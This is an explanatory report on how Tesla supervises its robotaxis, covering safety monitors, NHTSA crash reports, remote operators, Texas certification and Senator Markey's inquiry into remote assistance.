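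Tesla's plan also limits the weather the robotaxis can drive in. It allows light and moderate rain, fog and snow, but not flooding, heavy rain, hurricane-strength winds, or snowy or icy roads. When Tesla expects extreme weather, the robotaxis accept no new rides, and Tesla can order them to a charging station or parking lot. Tesla can base that order on a forecast or a public warning, so it need not depend on the car's cameras detecting the weather.

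That protection is missing when bad weather arrives without warning. The car is then supposed to recognise that conditions have become too bad and pull over by itself at the nearest safe place. In the crashes of owners' cars that NHTSA reviewed, the degradation detection system often failed to recognise such conditions.

### From the passenger seat to the driver's seat

At first the monitor sat in the front passenger seat "with a finger on a kill switch", according to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*. Tesla explained little about the job, and S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* called the monitors' role unclear. The switch may have been the door release, but this is only a guess based on Tesla's statement in the plan that opening a cabin door makes the car disengage its autonomous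 mode and park.

A monitor in the passenger seat can stop the car but can't easily steer it. Stopping is the right response to most dangers on a slow street, but on a highway a car that stops in its lane endangers the traffic behind it, and steering or accelerating may be safer. When Tesla added highways in September 2025, it moved the monitors to the driver's seat, where they could steer, brake and accelerate.

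Gizmodo described the change as a general move to the driver's seat, but Tesla stated that monitors sat there only on trips that involved highways. Gizmodo and Electrek suspected that the real reason was regulation, and Texas had passed a new law on commercial automated vehicles that year. Safety is enough to explain the change, though regulation may also have been a reason.

Sources also disagree about where the monitor sat during two crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts the monitor behind the wheel in both, but one happened in July 2025, when other accounts put monitors in the passenger seat. Tesla's report mentions only that a monitor was present. The car had no passengers, so the monitor may not have been in the usual seat, or Engadget may have assumed that the monitor was behind the wheel.

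Throughout this period, Tesla described the system as Level 4. In the August 2025 plan, it wrote that nobody would be in the driver's seat in autonomous mode. Eleven days later, it began putting monitors there for highway trips. SAE levels go by design intent, so a system can be labeled Level 4 while still using monitors, and the label doesn't establish that the software could operate without them.

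In the best-known near miss, a robotaxi drove towards an oncoming train in July 2025, on the day Musk enlarged the service area. Fortune (2025) took it as proof that humans still had to prevent collisions. Elias Martinez, who hosts the FSD Community Tracker, which collects data from FSD users, argued that the service was nowhere near safe enough to remove the monitors. A single incident can't establish a rate, but it was a bad sign for a service with so few cars and less than a month on the road.

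Incidents like this became public because someone filmed or described them. Tesla had chosen most of the early riders, and cars between rides had no rider to film them. The videos are therefore a poor guide to how often monitors stepped in.

### The 17 crash reports

NHTSA requires companies that run automated driving systems to report crashes, with a short narrative of each. For most of a year, Tesla was the only such company to fully black out every narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and several others published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that competitors could use its reports to assess its progress, and that it would "suffer financial harm".

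In May 2026, Tesla refiled the reports with the narratives visible. They cover 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all involving a 2026 Model Y with the automated driving system engaged and a monitor aboard. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, reproduced them and attributed eight to other road users, seven to contact made by the automated system and two to remote operators. A finer division shows what the monitors were up against:

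| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed | What the monitor did beforehand, according to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward | 7 | 0 to 2 mph | Nothing recorded |
| A car reversing the wrong way in a parking lot hit a moving Tesla | 1 | 6 mph | Nothing recorded |
| The Tesla, driven by software, hit a fixed object or something parked | 5 | 1 to 18 mph | Nothing recorded |
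| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 | 27 mph | Nothing recorded |
| A tyre punctured, then touched a kerb as the car pulled over | 1 | 17 mph | Nothing recorded |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into an object | 2 | 8 and 9 mph | Asked for remote help |

Electrek's conclusion that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes is true only if the remote operators' crashes count as human error. With those included, human error accounts for ten of the 17 crashes. Other road users alone account for just under half. A monitor could have done little about most of the crashes attributed to other road users, because a monitor can't stop an SUV from rolling into the back of a car waiting at a red light.

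Electrek lists 15 crashes with no reported injury, one with a minor injury and one in which the injured person went to hospital. That person was a safety monitor who reported pain after an SUV hit the Tesla from behind in a turning lane.

The five collisions with fixed or parked objects are the most informative about the monitors. The objects were:

- a metal chain across a parking lot entrance;
- a trailer hitch sticking out into a residential street;
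- a wooden electricity pole behind a reversing car;
- a kerb beside a parking space;
- the bed of a parked tow truck.

The software was driving each time, and neither the monitor nor any other supervisory layer stopped the car before it touched something. The monitor may have reacted too late, or not at all. A monitor may also have pressed the switch without Tesla mentioning it in the narrative.

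These cases are hard for any human supervisor. The Tesla's left mirror hit the tow truck at 4 mph, with a car parked on the other side of the street. A monitor in the right-hand seat has a poor view of the gap on the left and would have to judge it to within a few centimetres. At that speed, the car travels another 2.7 metres if the monitor takes 1.5 seconds to react. Monitors are probably much better at catching large dangers that develop in plain view, such as a train.

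Alvarez stressed that most of the incidents were minor, with an average speed of 5.9 mph. This average includes six cars that weren't moving. It also leaves out any crashes the monitors prevented, and they would have tried hardest to prevent the fast ones.

### The crashes that didn't happen

When a monitor stops a car in time to prevent a collision, there is no crash report, so the crash reports measure the software and the monitors together. Tesla presumably keeps its own records of these interventions, but no count of them seems to be public.

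The public crash reports don't show how many crashes the monitors prevented. Suppose that the software would have caused *N* crashes without monitors, and that the monitors prevented a share *m* of them. The public sees only the remaining *N*(1 − *m*). Alvarez attributes seven crashes to contact made by the software. If the monitors prevented none, *N* would also be seven. If they prevented half, it would be 14. At 90% it would be 70, and at 99% it would be 700. The seven reports are therefore consistent with anything from fairly good software to software that would crash almost every day without a monitor.

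Despite this, several publications turned the crash counts into a safety rating. In February 2026, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported an estimate by Electrek, which divided about 800,000 paid miles by 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Electrek put that rate at nearly four times that of human drivers.

The estimate has errors in both directions. It makes the system look worse than it is because it includes crashes that other people caused and divides by paid miles only. At least nine of the 17 crashes in the later reports happened with no passengers aboard, probably on miles that nobody paid for. But it also makes the system look better than it is, because a trained employee was ready to stop the car the whole time. Nobody can tell from public data which error is larger, so neither Tesla nor its critics can use the figure as evidence.

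Even a full list of interventions wouldn't show how often the monitors were needed, because a cautious monitor will sometimes stop a car that was about to stop by itself. That would require working out what each car would have done without the intervention. Tesla could do this, since it already replays real incidents in its simulator with newer software. The result would depend on how accurately the simulator predicts other road users, but it would be far more useful than the crash count.

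### Who checked the monitors?

Monitors prevent more crashes if they stay alert through the long stretches when the car makes no mistakes. A lawsuit filed in July 2026 makes the most specific public allegations about how Tesla managed people in this job. It concerns the fleet that tested FSD in Houston, not the Austin taxis, but Tesla used that fleet to prepare for the robotaxi service it opened in Houston in April 2026.

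Javier Medrano managed the fleet's safety operators, the employees who supervised the test cars. According to CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026), his duties included auditing videos of the driving, riding along every week, handling safety incidents and being on call. He is suing Tesla for his job back and financial compensation, alleging that he was responsible for 38 operators, that company policy allowed at most 15, and that Tesla fired him after he complained.

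The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* adds that the operators worked three shifts and that Medrano was their only manager. He says he once answered a call about a crash while asleep, and that the personnel department advised him to put his phone on "Do Not Disturb". In the complaint, he describes the cars as "rolling hazards on public streets".

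Campbell (2026), in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, summarised the suit as accusing Tesla of overextending its safety operators. But the ratio of operators to managers concerns the manager's workload, and each operator could still have had just one car to watch. The checking of operators would suffer. If a manager spent an hour a week riding with each of them, 15 operators would take 15 hours and 38 would take nearly a full working week, before any time spent on videos or incidents.

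These are one side's claims in an employment dispute, and no court has tested them. Tesla does not seem to have answered them publicly. If the numbers are right, the ratio was two and a half times the standard Tesla had set for supervising its supervisors, at a time when it was expanding. No figure for the ratio in Austin seems to exist.

### How Tesla removed the monitors

Tesla began offering public rides in Austin without a monitor aboard in January 2026, which Elluswamy announced on X (Awan, 2026, *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin*). At first, though, employees followed in other cars. According to The Drive (2026), a rider's video showed more than one car accompanying his robotaxi. Tesla seems to have done the same before the original launch, when onlookers filmed a Model Y with an empty driver's seat and another Tesla close behind.

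People in a following car could watch the robotaxi from outside and reach a stranded passenger quickly. It isn't clear whether they could prevent a collision. They would need a radio link that stops the car, or a very fast way to alert someone who has one, and nobody seems to have described such equipment publicly.

Tesla removed the monitors gradually. All 17 crashes up to March 2026, two months after the first rides without monitors, involved cars that had them. The cars without monitors probably drove too little in that time for any reportable crashes to be expected. In July 2025, Musk predicted that Tesla would offer robotaxi rides to about half the US population by the end of that year. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) pointed out that the service was still far short of that in June 2026.

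#### "Zero notable incidents"

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief told investors on July 22, 2026, that the unsupervised fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". These miles avoid the main problem with the earlier crash counts, because no monitor was aboard to step in when the software made a mistake. The strength of the claim depends on what "notable" means, which Tesla doesn't seem to have defined.

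If it means any crash that Tesla would have to report, the result is good. Electrek estimated that the monitored fleet crashed once every 57,000 miles. At that rate, the cars would have had six or seven crashes over the distance they drove, and the chance of having none would be about one in 800, so the software or the choice of roads would have to have improved a great deal.

If "notable" means serious, the claim gives almost no information about safety. Owners' cars under FSD in North America had about one major collision per five million miles in 2025. At that rate, the expected number of major collisions in 380,000 miles is less than 0.1. A fleet with ten times that rate would still have had an almost even chance of having none.

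There is some reason to suspect the weaker meaning. Two days before the investors' call, Electrek (2026) reported that a robotaxi had crashed in Houston while a remote operator was driving it. Tesla may have considered the crash too minor to be notable, or may not count miles driven remotely as unsupervised.

Tesla's unsupervised mileage then grew quickly. At an event on September 3, Tesla announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), which works out at roughly 100,000 miles a week since July. Part of the increase probably came from removing the remaining monitors in Austin. In August, *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (IT之家, 2026) reported that the whole Austin service might be unsupervised, based on two weeks of observations by Ethan McKanna, founder of the website Robotaxi Tracker. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally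 be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) was similarly cautious. An outside tracker can miss cars, so the observations are good evidence that monitors had become rare, but not that Tesla had removed them all.

Crash reports from the autumn are consistent with this. In September, a Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the crash narrative, which mentions the riders but no monitor. Tesla had recorded the monitor's presence in all 17 earlier narratives.

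### What Tesla filed in Texas

Without a monitor, a robotaxi in trouble has to stop safely by itself, and police or firefighters may be the first people to reach it. Texas's new rules address both situations, mostly by requiring assurances from the company. According to Texas DMV (2026), an operator must certify that each vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition, complies with traffic law and carries a recording device, and that the state has received a plan for emergency responders. The operator's authorisation doesn't expire.

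Tesla certified its software as Level 4 under these rules, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026), and the state listed Tesla Robotaxi, LLC as an authorised operator on the day the rules took effect. No test results behind the certification seem to be public. The state does publish the responder plans, which is an improvement on May 2025, when Austin's fire and transportation departments were still waiting for a plan from Tesla weeks before the launch, according to Fortune (2025).

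Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), dated April 27, is therefore the most detailed public account of what stops a Model Y robotaxi when nobody from Tesla is inside. It describes several triggers:

| Trigger | What Tesla designed the car to do | Who can start it again |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection or a hardware problem | Flash its hazard lights rapidly and try to pull over at the nearest safe place | Not specified |
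| Unexpected extreme weather | Pull over and park; Tesla's staff can then recover the car or its passengers | Not specified |
| A police car or other emergency vehicle following with lights and sirens | Pull over, park and disengage | A Tesla representative |
| A collision or an airbag deployment | Stop, park, disable autonomous mode where possible and call Tesla's staff | A Tesla representative, after reviewing the incident |
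| An unbuckled passenger seat belt or an open door | Disengage and park | Possibly the car itself |

The rule after a collision is one of the few supervisory layers whose logic Tesla has published. Once the car detects a crash, the network can't drive on until a person reviews what happened and explicitly switches autonomous mode back on. The rule can't prevent the first collision, but it can prevent further harm, such as dragging someone who is under the car. It works only if the car detects the crash, and it may not detect a minor one such as a scraped mirror.

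The door and seat belt give passengers a weaker way to stop the car. Tesla advises responders to block the door from closing so that the car doesn't re-engage. In the 2025 edition, it wrote that the car disengages when a door "opens", and in 2026 it changed this to "opens and remains open". The car may therefore set off again if a passenger shuts the door.

Pulling over after a fault is the part of the plan closest to the state's minimal risk condition. Finding a safe place and steering into it is a driving task, so the same network presumably does it. That works if a tyre or a data connection has failed. If the network itself is at fault, or the cameras are blind, the car would need simpler software that can stop it without them. The plan doesn't show whether the car has such software.

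In one of the 17 crash reports, uneven pavement punctured a rear tyre, and the car slowed, began a minimal risk manoeuvre and touched a kerb with the damaged tyre at 17 or 18 mph. Electrek dates the crash to December 2025 and Alvarez to January 2026. The system responded to the hardware fault as Tesla had designed it to, and the damage was slight. A monitor was aboard, but the report's narrative doesn't record any help from that person.

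Texas began enforcing the rules with an online complaint process, announced in Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Complaints can draw attention to bad driving, such as the speeding alleged in the school-zone petition to NHTSA, but they can't show whether a safety stop would work in a failure that hasn't happened yet.

### The Cybercab

In a Model Y without a monitor, someone could still climb into the driver's seat, and responders can ask Tesla for access to the controls. That isn't possible in the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals. It began service in September in "limited areas" of Austin, so Tesla's first restraint was again to restrict where the cars could drive. If a Cybercab blocks a junction, responders should first ask Tesla to move it remotely, according to Gizmodo. If that fails, they may have to push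 it and turn the front wheels by hand.

NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab on the day the car entered service. A manufacturer certifying its own car can argue that federal safety standards for equipment such as brake pedals and mirrors don't apply if the car lacks that equipment. NHTSA wants to know how far Tesla relied on such arguments and what technical data it had.

The audit therefore covers the vehicle and its paperwork, not the software that drives it. Tesla could pass without anyone examining how the network behaves when no human can take over. If it failed, it might have to add equipment or seek an exemption, which would affect the Cybercab much more than the Model Y robotaxis. The audit's estimate of 1,000 vehicles is probably not a count, since Tesla started with a small number and NHTSA later used the same figure for all Tesla robotaxis. No outcome seems to be public as of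 early December.

Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reported that four happened in driverless passenger service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a test driver, so Tesla still uses human supervisors when it tests Cybercabs at higher speeds. The low speeds of the crashes in passenger service are reassuring about severity so far, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the miles driven.

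Tesla's robotaxi service is growing. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's in one week of October, though Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally. In November, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) argued in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than miles. Removing the monitors could cause that, but so could new cities and busier streets. To separate these causes, Tesla would have to publish crashes and miles for cars with and without a monitor on the same roads in the same months.

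## What can Tesla's remote staff do?

Tesla's remote staff can advise a robotaxi that has asked for help and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. They can't take over a car moving faster than about 2 mph, so they can free a stuck robotaxi but can't do the job of the safety monitor who used to sit inside it. Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla reported from July 2025 to September 2026.

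Most of the public information about what Tesla's remote staff can do comes from a letter by Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, dated March 26, 2026. She was replying to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who in February had sent 14 questions about remote staff to Tesla, Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Motional, May Mobility and the trucking company Aurora. Tesla left several of the questions unanswered, and a senator's letter doesn't carry the daily penalties that NHTSA can impose for not answering. NHTSA had asked Tesla about the limits on remote operators in May 2025, but Tesla's answer isn't public.

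### Watching, advising and driving

Tesla's remote operators spend very little time watching cars. They monitor a queue of help requests from the driving software or riders. Internal software assigns each operator to a car, and operators can't connect to one whenever they like. Once connected, an operator receives video, sound and data from the car and can talk to the passengers.

This means that, unless a rider calls, a human checks on the driving software only when the software requests it. The software can request help when it stops because it can't determine what to do, but a mistake it doesn't detect gives it no reason to make a request. In May 2026 a robotaxi in Dallas turned into a parking lot at 5 mph and hit a thin metal chain across the entrance, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. Another had done the same in Austin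 eight months earlier. The software presumably hadn't detected the chain, in which case it would not have requested help.

Operators have more influence when they advise the car. Tesla lets them change its path, set a new destination or waypoint, lock and unlock the doors, and reboot the car's systems. They can also "nudge" the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. When an operator sets a new waypoint, the network still does all the driving. A nudge is closer to remote driving, although the operator orders a single movement rather than steering continuously.

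Direct driving is the third power. Tesla says operators don't drive its cars in normal operation and may do so only in rare cases, after every other available intervention has failed. It describes these conditions:

- The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when the operator takes over.
- The automated driving system must grant access.
- The operator can't exceed 10 mph, and the software limits acceleration too.
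- Before accepting commands, the software checks the quality of the connection and the health of the car.

Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says that remote staff can start driving a car directly only when it is at a standstill. The software may treat anything up to 2 mph as stationary, or Tesla may have described the rule loosely. Either way, remote staff cannot take direct control of a robotaxi travelling at 40 mph.

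These are explicit rules that software enforces around the driving system, and Tesla has published numbers for very few others. They restrict the human operator, and they show that Tesla's cars can cap the speed a driver can command. Tesla has not said whether a similar cap applies to the network's commands.

### What Tesla left out of its letter

Senator Edward J. Markey published the companies' letters on March 31 with a report from his office, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which adds figures from later correspondence. Tesla answered the questions about its staff fairly fully but skipped most of those that would show how well the arrangement works.

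| Subject | Tesla | The other six companies |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Austin, with Palo Alto in California as a backup; no staff numbers | Five use only US staff; about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines |
| Driving licence | A US licence held for at least three years, and a clean record | Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local licences; a few at Motional have none because of a disability |
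| Training | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases and a team lead's approval; no length given | About 60 days at Motional; retraining every six months at Waymo |
| Delay on the connection | No answer | Typical one-way delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds at four companies; worst cases of 333 at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility; nothing from Aurora |
| Cars per operator | No answer | No ratios, but Waymo gave the size of its fleet and the number of agents on duty |
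| How often cars need help | No answer | No figures |
| Crashes in which remote staff played a part | No answer | Motional reported none; the others listed none |

Tesla said that answering the remaining questions would reveal trade secrets. Several competitors gave the same reason for withholding the same information, so we can't infer anything distinctive about Tesla from its refusal to say how often remote staff assist its vehicles.

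The silence on delay is harder to excuse, because delay matters most for Tesla, the only one of the seven whose staff drive the cars. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote *assistance*.

By the time Tesla replied to the questions, including the one about crashes, operators had already driven at least two robotaxis into obstacles. Tesla was still redacting its crash reports then, and the public learned of both crashes in May.

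Waymo withheld its ratio of cars to agents, but it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The actual ratio is lower because the whole fleet is never on the road at once. An agent with dozens of cars can answer requests but can't watch every car continuously. If Tesla had one operator for every car, its operators could do so, but its description of the queue suggests that they don't.

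Tesla describes some supervision of the operators. Software is meant to detect inattention, team leads audit randomly chosen help requests, and an operator who chooses the wrong action goes back for coaching. A typical shift includes seven and a half hours of active work. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, although they only advise.

### Why the other companies don't drive remotely

The other six companies told Markey that their remote staff don't drive the vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's trucks cannot accept remote steering, braking or acceleration. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest manoeuvres. In Motional's example, an agent suggests two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area, and the car makes them itself, but only if it determines that they are safe.

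Waymo has a narrow exception for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. The robotaxi in the Houston crash was at the end of a residential street, not on the kind of fast road Waymo described, although Electrek thought the tool fitted that crash almost exactly.

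Delay is one reason to avoid remote driving. Another is the operator's limited view through the car's sensors, according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*, which relays reporting by WIRED. Both problems matter less when remote staff only advise the car, because it keeps checking the road while it waits for the advice.

That protection depends on the car rejecting bad advice. Markey's office writes that all seven companies promised their cars would do this, but only six of the published letters include that promise. Tesla's letter gives limits, such as those on speed and connection, but not the promise, though Tesla may have made it in later correspondence. This matters because an operator can obey all those limits and still drive the car into a wall at low speed.

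Remote advice can also be dangerous when a car's software follows it over what the sensors should show. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Nobody was driving the car remotely, and its software could have rejected the information but didn't.

### Five crashes under remote control

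Tesla's reports to NHTSA describe five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) covers the two newest and summarises the earlier ones.

| Date and place | What happened | Speed | Did Tesla code the driver as remote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car wouldn't proceed; the operator accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | No |
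| January 2026, Austin | The monitor asked for help with navigation; the operator drove into a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph | No |
| May 2026, Houston | While getting the car out of a dead-end street, the operator took it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph | Yes, for the first time |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car was wedged between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV; the operator moved forward and touched the SUV | 0.4 mph | Yes |
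| August 2026, Austin | The operator drove through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster and hit the dumpster | About 1 mph | Yes |

The damage was slight. One person had a minor injury in the first crash, presumably the monitor, since the car had no passengers.

In November Motorhead also counted five such crashes in NHTSA's data. Its details match Lambert's list, with three crashes after Tesla began running cars without monitors in January and two in which Tesla failed to mark a remote driver, so the crash count is sound. But Motorhead's subtitle has teleoperators "intervening 5 times", which mixes up crashes with interventions. Tesla doesn't have to file a report when an operator frees a car without hitting anything, and the number of those interventions is unknown.

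Lambert makes a similar mistake when he stresses that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, because crash reports would not normally include takeovers that ended safely. About 466 days passed between the launch in June 2025 and the end of September 2026. If operators drove a robotaxi once a day in total across the fleet, they crashed about one time in 93, and if they did so ten times a day, about one time in 930. The first rate would be poor even for awkward spots, while the second might be tolerable at walking speed.

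The change in coding may mean less than it seems to, because the first two cars each had a monitor aboard whom Tesla could have treated as the operator on the form. Once the monitors had gone, "remote" was the accurate answer. Motorhead also points out that Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, so sorting the data by that field alone will attribute human mistakes to the software.

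For comparison, Motorhead found that none of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 described a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. That fits what the two companies told Markey. Their remote staff could still have contributed to a crash, because a short narrative might omit bad advice they gave.

Nothing in the car prevented these five collisions. A fence, a barricade, an SUV and a dumpster are large objects, and at such low speeds even a late brake command would have stopped the car within a metre or two. Either Tesla's collision checks don't apply to a remote driver, or they didn't detect the obstacle in time, or Tesla relaxes them so that an operator can drive through a tight gap. Relaxing them would be reasonable in Dallas, where strict checks might have kept the car from moving at all.

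### What half a second does

May Mobility's worst delay was 500 milliseconds. A car covers 2.2 metres in that time at 10 mph, and 8.9 metres at 40 mph.

With a remote driver, the car can travel that distance twice, once while the picture reaches the operator and again while the command reaches the car. Suppose each transmission takes 500 milliseconds, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react, and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

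| Distance covered | At 10 mph | At 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| While the picture travels to the operator | 2.2 m | 8.9 m |
| While the operator reacts | 6.7 m | 26.8 m |
| While the command travels to the car | 2.2 m | 8.9 m |
| While the car brakes | 1.4 m | 22.8 m |
| Total | about 13 m | about 68 m |

A driver in the car who reacted equally quickly would stop in about 8 metres at 10 mph and 50 metres at 40 mph. So even if Tesla dropped its 2 mph rule, remote operators would be poor at preventing collisions at normal speeds. They would also have to be watching the right car already, because a request that waited in a queue for a few seconds would be answered too late to avoid a child running into the road.

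Tesla's delay may be much shorter than this, and its software is supposed to reject commands when the connection is bad. Tesla hasn't published how bad the connection must be.

Delay could have contributed to the first two crashes, since a car at 9 mph travels two metres in half a second. It is a less convincing explanation for the later ones, because a car at 0.4 mph covers only nine centimetres in that time. The operator's view, or just the tightness of the space, is a likelier cause of those. Discussing the first two crashes in WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, independent researcher Noah Goodall asked what the operators can see and how much delay they are working with.

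### Tesla's case for remote driving

Tesla presents remote driving as a redundancy measure. If a robotaxi stops in what the company calls a "compromising position", an operator can move it promptly instead of leaving it there until a first responder or a Tesla employee arrives. This is a good argument, because a company that can only advise its cars has no quick way to move one that blocks a fire engine and rejects every suggestion. Motional says that its vehicle stays where it is in that situation and that nearby staff may have to go out to it. A Cybercab that can't be driven remotely may have to be pushed.

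Remote driving also doesn't by itself disprove Tesla's claim to Level 4. The SAE standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, but a car that stops safely by itself and then waits for someone to drive it away can still be Level 4. Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, accepts that the five crashes don't disqualify the company.

The crashes fit the argument less well. Tesla calls remote driving the last resort, but in the July 2025 and January 2026 crashes, an employee was in the car and could presumably have moved it, changing seats if necessary. Tesla wrote its letter after those crashes, so its policy may have been looser at the time. In the other crashes, the cars were in a dead end, a gap beside a truck and an alley. Some may have been in somebody's way, but the narratives don't describe any danger that required a remote operator to move them immediately.

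A 10 mph limit is also high for the purpose. At that speed a car has 25 times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph, Waymo's limit. The higher speed does let an operator clear a junction in a few seconds, rather than nearly half a minute at 2 mph. Tesla could keep the 10 mph limit for such cases and require walking pace near obstacles, which is roughly how careful drivers behave.

Remote control also creates a security risk. Aurora argues that because its trucks can't accept remote control, an outsider can't steer one either. Tesla has to protect a channel that can move the car. It requires operators to log in with a hardware security device, encrypts the communications and has certified its security framework to an international standard for vehicles. The speed cap would also limit what an intruder could do, provided the car enforces it and the intruder can't switch it off over the network.

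### Markey's findings and his bill

Markey's office reached five main findings:

- No company would disclose how often its remote staff step in.
- Only Waymo uses staff overseas.
- Only Waymo has a substantial share of staff without US driving licences.
- Delays vary from company to company, with each apparently setting its own threshold for safety.
- The Waymo school-bus incident casts doubt on the claim that cars ignore dangerous advice.

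Waymo had disclosed at a Senate hearing in February that it uses staff in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two of the report's five findings concern Waymo's staffing, and the school-bus incident also involved Waymo. The findings on staff location and licences are favourable to Tesla. But the report calls Tesla's refusal to disclose how often staff intervene "especially concerning", because its operators can drive the cars and the company has a record of overstating the cars' autonomy.

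Markey concluded that policymakers should set clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. In his March 31, 2026 letter to NHTSA, he asked the agency to investigate, but conceded that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. NHTSA doesn't seem to have announced an investigation of the industry's remote operations.

Markey also promised a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, how long the delay may be and what qualifications they need, and would require companies to report on their operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Tesla already keeps its operators in the United States and requires US licences, so the rules on delay and reporting would affect it most. Markey's office said in March that he would introduce the bill "soon", but he doesn't seem to have done so by early December.

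Two other proposals overlap with it. Markey's AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January, would make companies report their mileage and unplanned stoppages. Stoppages are the events most likely to lead to a call for remote help, so those figures would give at least a rough idea of how often Tesla's cars need it. The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote assistants and remote drivers to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026), but it covers commercial vehicles such as driverless trucks.
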